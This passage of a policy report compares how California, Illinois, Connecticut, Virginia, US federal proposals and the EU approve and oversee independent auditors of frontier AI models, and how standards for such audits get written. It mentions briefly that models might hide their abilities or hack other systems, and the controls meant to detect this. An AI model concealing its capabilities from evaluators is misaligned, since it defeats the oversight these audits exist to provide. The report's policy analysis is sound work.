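A developer has little legal incentive to hire an IVO. In an early version of SB 813, a developer sued for harm could have defended itself by showing that an approved body had certified its model. A later version turned this into a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. In the final version, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. Weakening the protection was sensible, because strong legal protection would have given developers good reason to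 look for the most lenient certifier.

### The dispute over the California laws

The philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network (2026) supported both bills in June as a "thoughtful and durable framework" for AI safety. Newsom signed because recent incidents had reinforced the need for safeguards, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, emphasises that the scheme is voluntary and flexible.

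The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the accounting firm EY, opposed SB 813 in a letter written a week before the legislative session ended. It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before it starts approving verifiers. It also objected that the bill set few minimum qualifications for applicants, who would not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, a recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. Its third main concern was that California's criteria could diverge from international standards.

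The complaint about qualifications is accurate, and the enacted text did not fix it. The complaint about timing is weaker, because evaluators take years to train and compulsory audits in Illinois begin the same day California's criteria are due. If California waited for its own mandate before deciding what makes a good auditor, other states' mandates would take effect first.

Fragmentation is a real risk because SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent reports only "to the extent practicable". If California, Connecticut, Virginia and the federal government each set up their own approval process, an evaluator with 20 staff would have to apply four times to do the same work. The Alliance would rather build on international accreditation, which is the right long-term aim. But until a scheme covers frontier testing, requiring accreditation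 would favour firms that certify management systems over people who know how to test models. California could instead accept any relevant accreditation as evidence and write its own criteria only for skills that no accreditation covers.

The Alliance also prefers impact assessments, which companies conduct themselves. These may help a company notice risks, but they give no assurance to a reader who doubts the company's word.

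Lastly, the Alliance fears that companies will buy audits to defend themselves in lawsuits. SB 813 makes an audit relevant in court if it followed a standard "identified" under the law, but doesn't specify who identifies standards or how. The bill should clarify this, but without some legal pressure, companies may not buy audits under a voluntary scheme.

Another new California law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). These audits could become the most common work for those on the register, though they have little to do with the dangers that frontier evaluators study.

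### Illinois: a compulsory audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet these criteria, whichever is later.

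#### Who may do the audit

No agency approves Illinois auditors. The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring such people as subcontractors. This may work well if the specialists design the tests and can object to the conclusions, but badly if they are involved in name only.

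The Act doesn't specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate its competence, so in practice the developer will decide whether the auditor is competent. The Attorney General could later sue the developer for failing to obtain the audit the Act requires, and a court might then have to judge the auditor's competence. That process would be slow and expensive, and the public might have relied on the audit for years before the court ruled.

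Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on its findings. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer surely counts, but a large consulting contract might not. It is also unclear whether the ban covers shares owned by the auditor's staff rather than the firm, although the report must disclose staff members' conflicts of interest. Unlike California, Illinois has no explicit rule against auditing one's own work, so a firm that helped write a developer's safety framework could argue that it may also audit the developer's compliance with that framework.

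#### What the auditor can see and check

The auditor gets access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This is a strong right to documents, but the Act does not mention access to the model itself. The hacking team could demand test reports and monitoring records but would have a harder time getting a version of the model without safeguards.

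It might not need one, because the audit concerns compliance. The Act requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The auditor checks whether the developer has done so and examines its internal controls in detail. If the framework commits the developer to a cyberattack test before every release, the auditor has to find out whether the test happened but doesn't have to repeat it. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it.

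Illinois law lets developers impose security rules on auditors, such as bans on copying documents or taking notes. California requires registered auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years. The two states' requirements for safety frameworks are very similar, so a developer may well want one audit to cover both. From 2029, California could then require the auditor to keep records that the developer had forbidden it to keep. The auditor would have to resolve this conflict before signing a contract, perhaps by having the developer store the records under seal.

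#### Publication and penalties

The report must name the people involved, describe the method and the information reviewed, disclose conflicts of interest and include the lead auditor's signature. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, for example to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report.

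A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest developer covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single moderately thorough audit costs about the same amount, so the fine alone gives a developer little reason to pay for a good one. Bad publicity may be a stronger incentive. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor, even for poor work.

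MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start gives the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires. The field probably has less time than that, because developers will likely want to choose their auditors well before then.

### Connecticut's pilot and Virginia's study

Connecticut's pilot lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs. The pilot was first part of Senate Bill 5, a broad AI law that the state enacted on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). HB 5222, a consumer protection bill, then replaced that version with a substantially similar one, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026).

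Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a model in which the state sets safety goals, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) develop technical criteria and check AI products against them. Developers can choose whether to take part. A developer whose product passes gets a seal of approval and evidence it can use if someone sues. Fathom argues that this approach keeps pace with the technology and makes up for governments' lack of technical staff.

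The second argument is strong, but the same lack of staff makes it hard for a consumer protection department to choose the five IVOs or notice when one is too lenient. Competition could encourage more leniency, because if every seal carries the same weight in court, developers would prefer the IVO that is easiest to satisfy. Gujarat's state-certified pollution auditors faced the same incentive.

Unlike the other state laws, the pilot includes an outside evaluation. A policy institute at the University of Connecticut will recommend whether to make the pilot permanent and whether to recognise other states' IVOs. The institute would learn most by having two IVOs assess the same product without seeing each other's results. If they disagreed, the state would know that its seal depended on which IVO awarded it.

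Virginia has not authorised any IVOs, although WilmerHale lists it with Connecticut and California as a state that has enacted an IVO law. According to Virginia Public Access Project's *SB384* (2026), the original bill would have had a state technology agency license IVOs. The law that passed, reproduced in Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission to study whether such a framework is feasible. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what a framework would cost and, if it recommends one, whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme.

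The commission's report was due on 1 November 2026. Virginia General Assembly's *JCOTS* (2026), a budget amendment approved in committee, set aside $25,000 for the work. That is less than a tenth of the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for one limited audit, so the study is unlikely to include its own testing. Even if the report is favourable, the legislature would have to pass another law to create a licence.

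### Federal proposals

A national licence would save evaluators from having to apply in every state. In June 2026, two members of Congress, one from each party, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, DLA Piper explains, large frontier developers would hire IVOs to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee the IVOs. The draft makes CAISI, the US government body that tests frontier models, responsible for licensing.

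CAISI is better placed than a state agency to recognise a good evaluator because it has evaluated AI systems itself. But it has few resources, and licensing would take experts away from testing. The two jobs also conflict, and ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditation bodies from doing both. If Congress chooses CAISI, it should at least require the agency to keep its licensing staff separate from its testers and let rejected applicants appeal to someone else.

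Illinois's emergency management agency must designate federal rules that developers can follow in place of the state Act if those rules require outside audits at least as strict as the state's and meet certain other conditions. A federal licensing law could qualify, but the White House accord could not in its present form because it is voluntary.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would require outside testing of frontier models and put evaluators inside the companies that build them. Anthropic already has an embedded METR team, so it would have less to change than most of its competitors. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but its value would depend on the quality of the testers. Congress would need to decide who qualifies before the requirement took effect, or it would repeat the gap in Illinois's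 law.

### The European Union

#### Evaluators of general-purpose models

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should have "adequately qualified" independent outsiders evaluate those models, in addition to running their own tests. Evaluators qualify if they have significant expertise in the risk they are testing, are skilled and experienced in evaluating models, and meet the code's security and confidentiality requirements. To count as independent, they must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through management, and must reach their conclusions free of its control.

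The code asks evaluators to have expertise in the particular risk they assess, which fits the case for accrediting them one domain at a time. But no public body approves evaluators under the code. The developer decides whether a team is qualified and independent, and the European Commission may question that decision later. The ban on financial dependence is also hard to apply in such a small market. A nonprofit that gets a sixth of its income from one developer may or may not be independent, depending on how easily it could replace the money.

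The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

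An exception like this is necessary while there are only a few hundred specialists. But a developer could make its search fail by offering low pay, too little time or poor access. The Commission could guard against this by asking for the terms of the offer and each evaluator's reason for declining. A public list of accredited evaluators would help even more, because the Commission could ask why the developer had not hired any of them.

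The code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is binding. If a developer of general-purpose models breaks the Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission cannot use this power to fine an evaluator for poor work.

#### Notified bodies for high-risk systems

The AI Act is much stricter about notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. Each member state has an authority that designates them. An applicant lists the kinds of AI system it wants to assess and submits an accreditation certificate, if it has one, or documents showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. On paper, this prevents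 a lax national authority from quietly approving an inadequate body for the whole EU market.

A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not design AI systems or advise on them. It needs liability insurance and enough expertise of its own to judge the work of its subcontractors. Under the Illinois Act, by contrast, an audit firm could get most of its technical expertise from subcontractors without employing anyone who could judge their work.

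National authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. A notified body that breaks its main duties can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower if it is a small firm.

The EU's strictest rules for AI evaluators apply only to assessments of certain high-risk systems. Most providers of high-risk systems for uses such as hiring or credit scoring can assess their own products. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as medical devices. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. A frontier model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful, so these rules do not cover evaluators of the most powerful models.

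Designation doesn't guarantee good work either. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body for medical devices when it missed the breast implant fraud at PIP.

### The regimes compared

The table leaves out Connecticut's pilot, Virginia's study and the federal proposals, none of which yet sets rules for a whole market.

| Regime | Must developers use an evaluator? | Who approves the evaluator, and how? | Main independence rules | Start | Penalty |
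|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California register (AB 1405) | No | A state agency records what the auditor files | No interest likely to impair judgement; no auditing of own work | 1 January 2029 | Auditor loses registration; referral to the Attorney General |
| California IVOs (SB 813) | No | The same agency judges an application | No pay tied to findings; no control by the assessed company | Criteria due 1 January 2028 | IVO loses designation |
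| Illinois | Yes, every year | Nobody; the developer chooses | No financial interest in either direction; no pay tied to findings | 1 January 2028 | Developer pays up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU code | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Nobody; the developer judges | No financial, operational or management dependence | In use since August 2025 | Developer, if it breaks the AI Act |
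| EU notified bodies | Only for some high-risk systems | A national authority, using accreditation or equivalent documents | No advice or design work; no ties to the provider or its competitors | High-risk duties from December 2027 | Notified body loses designation or pays a fine |

California is preparing to approve evaluators, but only Illinois requires developers to hire one, and it doesn't require that evaluator to be approved. The two states could fix this without new legislation. Illinois's Attorney General could announce that hiring a California IVO with relevant expertise will count as strong evidence that the auditor is competent. Evaluators would then have more reason to seek California's designation, and Illinois developers would have a safe choice of auditor. But California's criteria may not arrive until the day the Illinois duty begins, which would probably be too late for the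 first audits. California's agency could help by publishing draft criteria in early 2027.

None of the laws in the table requires anyone to watch an evaluator at work or give it a problem with a known answer. The EU comes closest, since an accredited notified body has normally gone through a witnessed assessment, but a body can also apply without accreditation. California's agency has the clearest chance to do better because it has not yet written its criteria. It could require every applicant to pass a proficiency test in the kind of work the applicant wants to do.

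The US state laws also focus on controls and compliance. An auditor could satisfy the Illinois Act without prompting the model. Only the EU code clearly calls for outsiders to investigate the hacking team's central question, how much the model would help a real attacker, and it lets the developer decide who is qualified to do so.

Finally, every regime in the table lets the company under review choose and pay its evaluator, as Gujarat's plants did. Illinois and SB 813 ban fees that depend on the findings, but an evaluator could still lose its next contract over an unfavourable report.

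## How talks between industry and government produce standards

Under California's SB 813, an audit counts as evidence in court if it followed an identified standard, but nobody has yet identified one for frontier evaluations. In the United States, a one-page accord that six developers signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026 has so far left the writing of such a standard mostly to developers.

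### From a complaint to an assessor's checklist

Suppose two evaluators report very different cyberattack scores for the same model because one let the model use ten times as many tokens. Insurers complain that they cannot compare the reports, and a government body agrees to host talks. A small group drafts a rule that every report must give scores at three token budgets and state whether the score was still rising at the largest.

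Outsiders then comment on the draft. A university group might object that the largest budget costs more than its annual grant. Next, several evaluators try the rule on the same frozen model and find that some measure budgets in tokens and others in dollars. The drafters fix the wording, and the forum's members adopt the text.

An accreditation body cannot use the standard until it has criteria that an assessor can check. For example, a criterion might require the assessor to pick three past reports and compare the stated budgets with the logs. If models are still improving at the largest of the three budgets a year later, the forum will have to revise the rule.

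Someone can block or bend the rule at every step.

| Step | Who can block it | How someone could bend it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the problem | A large developer or the government, by staying away | Choose a problem that is easy to solve |
| Drafting | Employers of the few experts, by not releasing them | Write the first text, which others then only amend |
| Comment | The host, by keeping the draft private | Send hundreds of edits that small organisations have no time to answer |
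| Trial | Developers, by refusing access to models | Try the rule only on cases that everyone passes |
| Adoption | Any group with enough votes | Recruit extra voters, or change "must" to "should" |
| Assessment criteria | Accreditation bodies, if they have no qualified assessors | Issue an official interpretation that favours one company |
| Revision | Members who are content with the old text | Let the standard go out of date |

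Two US Supreme Court cases show how companies have gained control of a step in setting or interpreting standards, even in organisations with formal rules and a public purpose. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a national safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and attend its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive who helped run a committee on boiler safety used an official interpretation of its code to make a competitor's product look unsafe.

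### The White House accord

The accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president. The White House's December statement lists SpaceX instead of xAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) goes through the text almost clause by clause. Each company promises four layers of control:

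1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
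4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write updated safety standards and best practices as models improve. These meetings are the accord's only mechanism for producing standards. The accord does not provide for a neutral chair, a date for a first draft, or seats for evaluators or the public.

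The accord set no deadlines, but according to Stan, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. By the same date, the companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

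#### What the accord leaves open

As Desai points out, the accord does not define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. It is also vague about the scope of the work. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, and a company could satisfy that description with a review of its paperwork. But the December statement has the auditor "monitor model safety", which could mean watching the models continuously. Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

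The accord also does not require companies to publish the auditor's report. It states that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, but it sends the report to a committee of the company's own board. It also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and have no findings a year later.

The deadlines are also in the wrong order. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the controls the auditor will check, so they will have to agree on scope and price before they know the criteria. An auditor could use that month to point out draft standards that are too vague to check, but if it helps write them, it will later audit its own work. The January standards are also internal, so six companies could set six different minimums, and none would cover how an auditor should do its job.

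Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody has announced a way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

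### How the companies shaped the outcome

Some of the companies had earlier discussed something much stronger. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the proposal on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers.

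By mid-September, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Two weeks later, Trump and all six companies signed an accord that creates no such body. Zuckerberg told reporters that the company leaders had drafted the accord's list of principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

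Zuckerberg's advice may not have decided the matter, because the administration already preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. The vice president praised that preference on the day of the signing, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. But this sequence does show how few people had a say. The companies that will have to follow the accord wrote its principles, and the evaluators did not sign it, though they will have to apply it.

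The day before the signing, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also follow FINRA's model, although the three companies had first wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

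The comparison with FINRA is misleading if the new authority has no government oversight. US law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. A FINRA member that dislikes a rule cannot leave and keep trading, whereas a developer could leave the new authority at any time, and Meta, Nvidia and xAI may never join. If the authority and the accord's regular meetings both produce standards, an evaluator with six clients might have to follow two sets of rules.

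### How other forums compare

| Forum | Who decides | Main output | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies; a government task force presses for dates | Four layers of control and five dated promises | Dates about two months after signing; no standards yet |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading developers | Reports on shared practices | Quick, since few members have to agree |
| NIST | A US government agency, after public comment | Voluntary frameworks and guidance | About two years for its main AI framework |
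| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, with one vote each | International standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Up to three years per standard |
| CEN and CENELEC | European national standards bodies; the Commission must also accept the result | Standards that help companies comply with the AI Act | Missed an April 2025 deadline |
| EU code of practice | Independent chairs, after several rounds of comment | A voluntary code for general-purpose models | About nine months |

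Four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum can publish quickly because its members face similar technical problems and don't need agreement from outsiders. Its work on third-party assessment is useful as an account of what developers find practical. But evaluators cannot join, so no member has an interest in objecting when a report describes deep access as infeasible.

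The Appia Foundation works with two layers of specifications and wants companies to reuse evidence as an AI system passes along the supply chain from one firm to the next. Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling tool built on a frontier model. If the model's developer passes on an evaluator's report about the model, the toolmaker only has to test what it added. This could save scarce evaluators much repeated work. But reusing a report could also spread its mistakes through hundreds of products, so each report would have to state the model version, the safeguards and the evaluator's scope of accreditation. The toolmaker would have to retest if it had removed a safeguard.

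#### NIST and CAISI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of CAISI, has shown that a government body can run an open process nearly on schedule. In January 2021, Congress gave NIST two years to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for information, held workshops, published two full drafts and received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations. It finished the framework in January 2023, a few weeks late.

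The resulting framework was widely used, but it has no pass mark and each organisation can follow it in its own way, so an accreditation body couldn't refuse an evaluator for failing to meet it. In 2025, NIST began experimenting with "zero drafts", rough texts that it writes with public input and then hands to a formal standards body. This could shorten the slowest part of the process, because the committee would start with a text that outsiders had already criticised.

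CAISI works more closely with developers, some of which let it test their models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, sees a danger in this and criticised a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements nobody has agreed on and for having CAISI develop them later with the companies it measures. The institute compares the framework's undefined terms with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report four years after Congress passed it.

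The administration's testing framework of August 2026 shows why drafts need to be public. Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies at the White House and produced voluntary rules that they kept private, so outside evaluators could not follow the rules or point out mistakes in them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy.

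#### ISO and IEC

SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC committee for AI. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, which send experts, many of them company employees. At the main ballot, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 36 countries voted, it would take ten votes against to block the draft. A single company cannot block a draft, but one that sends experts through several countries' delegations can strongly influence the text.

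This system produces standards that accreditation bodies in many countries can use, which neither the accord nor the Frontier Model Forum has done. But it is slow. The standard for firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 came 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself, and an evaluator's harness may be obsolete sooner than that. ISO standards should therefore contain the requirements that last, such as keeping logs and validating methods, and leave token budgets to a document that experts can update every few months.

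### What Europe's delay shows

The EU's AI Act depends on standards more than any other AI law does. If a company follows a harmonised standard (one that the European Commission requested and then accepted), regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by 30 April 2025. The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products.

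CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. The request had come before lawmakers finished the Act, many of the topics had no established methods, and most of the experts were volunteers with other jobs. In October 2025, the two bodies let small groups finish the late drafts and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if an earlier ballot had been favorable. These changes saved time, but skipping the final vote gave critics one less chance to object.

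A month later, the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were not ready. The duties would begin some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than fixed dates. The final law uses only the fixed dates, December 2027 and August 2028. Lawmakers were right to drop the link to the standards, because a company that dreaded the duties could have postponed them by sending its experts to argue about every clause.

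Companies also complained, reasonably, that without standards they would have had to guess what the law required, and a wrong guess would hurt small firms most. A government could avoid both problems by keeping the legal date fixed and preparing its own simple interim rule in case the standard is late. Developers would then have a reason to finish the standard on time, since the government's rule might suit them less.

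The EU did better with its code of practice for general-purpose models. Independent experts chaired the drafting, nearly 1,000 people took part, and the chairs published three drafts before the final version in July 2025, which was about two months late. Developers also met separately with the chairs, which other participants resented. But outsiders could compare each draft with the last and see which promises had become weaker.

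### Should industry lead?

Developers have two good arguments for leading the work. They know their models best, and they can move quickly. Trump made the first when he told reporters that these models are so complex that outsiders find it very hard to get into them. House Speaker Mike Johnson's view of a recent House report on AI supported the second. Duball reports that Johnson considered its proposals already "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord's path to self-regulation a positive step in many ways, though one that leaves other questions unanswered.

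Developers know how they trained a model and where its safeguards tend to fail, which is a reason to include them in talks on standards but not to let them write the rules alone. Evaluators know how developers' own tests can mislead, and government institutes have found flaws that developers missed. OpenAI itself argues, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computing environments that no private company can replicate.

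The better argument for these talks is their speed. Six competitors agreed on an accord within weeks, while ISO can take years, but they did it by leaving out everything difficult. Two months later, evaluators still couldn't learn from the accord what to test or report. NIST spent two years on its framework, but it produced dozens of pages that thousands of organisations could start using.

The risk of capture is also greater in frontier AI than in steel conduit or boilers. A rejected manufacturer can hire engineers to prove that its product is safe, as plastic conduit makers did, but the public can't easily prove that a standard for testing unreleased models is too weak, because AI companies hold the evidence. Most of the people who could notice are evaluators, who depend on the same companies for access and income.

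Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, rejects the whole approach, arguing that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. Pascal is right that companies need an outside reason to follow a standard, but courts and regulators often look to industry standards to decide what a careful developer does. A weak standard could therefore protect a careless developer in court, so supporters of liability have a reason to help write standards instead of leaving them to industry.

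### What a useful dialogue would contain

The accord's regular meetings could still produce a standard. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a working group on the accord. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on AI risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), but did not discuss new rules.

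The working group first needs a deadline and a narrow mandate, because one as broad as "improve AI safety" would take years. It could write the minimum terms for an external audit under the accord: who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must examine, what the company must publish and when the auditor must finish. A draft by 12 February is realistic because evaluators, developers and government institutes have already written much of the material. The group could adapt the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions on independence, the government network's best-practice document and OpenAI's playbook.

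Evaluators and the public need to be able to vote on standards as well as attend the talks. A committee of 15 could have five members from developers, five from evaluators and five from outside both industries, such as insurers, consumer groups and academics. If a standard needs ten votes, no group can block it alone, but developers and evaluators could together outvote the outsiders. They might approve audits that are lucrative for evaluators and undemanding for developers. If a standard needs 11 votes, any group can block it alone, including developers, so ten is the better threshold for a first standard. To protect the outsiders, the committee should publish every objection from a losing group with the committee's response. It should also pay members from small organisations for their time, since a consumer group cannot match a developer's full-time policy staff.

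The chair should have no recent income from developers or evaluators and should not run a government programme that depends on the talks succeeding. Clayton and Cairncross would be better as sponsors who set the deadline than as chairs who judge each disputed sentence, because the administration has already presented the accord as a success.

Publishing drafts would let outsiders catch mistakes, but only if the committee also explains its changes. If one draft requires ten days' notice before a company redacts a finding and the next requires none, the committee should say who asked for the change and why. The committee can keep dangerous test details in a confidential annex, which it should show to at least one evaluator who had no part in writing it.

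Before a committee adopts a standard, three or four evaluators should try the draft on the same model and company records. In a hypothetical trial, their cyberattack scores might range from 30% to 65% when they use their own methods, and from 48% to 56% when they follow the draft. The draft would then have made their reports easier to compare, though all of them could still be failing to draw out the model's full capabilities. If the range stayed as wide as before, the draft would not have made the scores more comparable, however precise its wording. Audit terms need a trial too. Two auditors could read the same monitoring records separately and see whether they reach the same conclusion. None of the forums in the table has made such a trial a condition of adopting an AI standard.

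Competition law is a further reason for open procedures. Rivals who meet regularly may be tempted to agree on prices, release dates or evaluators to avoid. A competition lawyer should approve each agenda and attend the meetings, and each company should choose its own evaluator from those who qualify. Talks about slowing development need the most care, since a private agreement among competitors to delay products could break the law even if its purpose is safety. US law limits the damages a standards organisation can face if it notifies the authorities and has open, balanced procedures with a right of appeal, so a closed meeting of six developers would not qualify.

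*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, helps lead the task force. The chairman could therefore tell the companies early which topics are safe to discuss. But an official who helped organise the talks is badly placed to rule on a complaint from a small developer or evaluator excluded from them. The Justice Department's competition lawyers could handle those complaints instead.

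Finally, an accreditation body should join the drafting from the start and write the assessment criteria alongside the standard. Otherwise evaluators could wait another 19 months, as certifiers of AI management systems did. If the working group published a draft in February, ran trials in the spring and adopted the standard by the summer of 2027, an accreditation body would have a few months to recognise its first evaluators provisionally before compulsory audits start in Illinois on 1 January 2028. The six companies could make this timetable more credible by agreeing, in the contracts they sign this December, to move each audit to the new standard once it exists.

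## When a stated expectation is specific and realistic enough to use

Before a committee adopts a requirement, it should check that the requirement is specific and realistic. Suppose the White House working group publishes a draft that requires "a robust assessment by a qualified independent expert". Hardly anyone would vote against it, even though an accreditation body could not use it to turn down an evaluator and a developer could not tell whether it had complied.

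A requirement is specific if two competent assessors who examine the same evidence would reach the same verdict on whether someone has met it. To make that likely, the text should set out who must act, what they must examine and do, what evidence they must have, what result counts as a pass, the deadline and any exceptions. A requirement is realistic if today's evaluators can meet it with existing methods and the access, time and money they are likely to get.

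A requirement can be specific but unrealistic, or realistic but too vague to assess. "Prove by 31 January that the model never hides its abilities" is specific, since any two assessors would agree that nobody had met it, but no known method can prove this. "Consider the model's risks" is easy to meet, but assessors could disagree about whether a one-page memo was enough.

### Measuring agreement between assessors

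A committee can measure how specific a draft is by giving two assessors the records of 50 past evaluations and asking each to decide, separately, which ones comply. Simply counting how often they agree would be misleading, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

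A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In an invented example, each assessor passes 30 of the 50 cases, or 60%. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would pass a case 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both would fail it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. The committee tries two wordings of the same requirement:

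| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Both assessors pass the case | 25 | 20 |
| Both fail it | 15 | 10 |
| They disagree | 10 | 20 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.17 |

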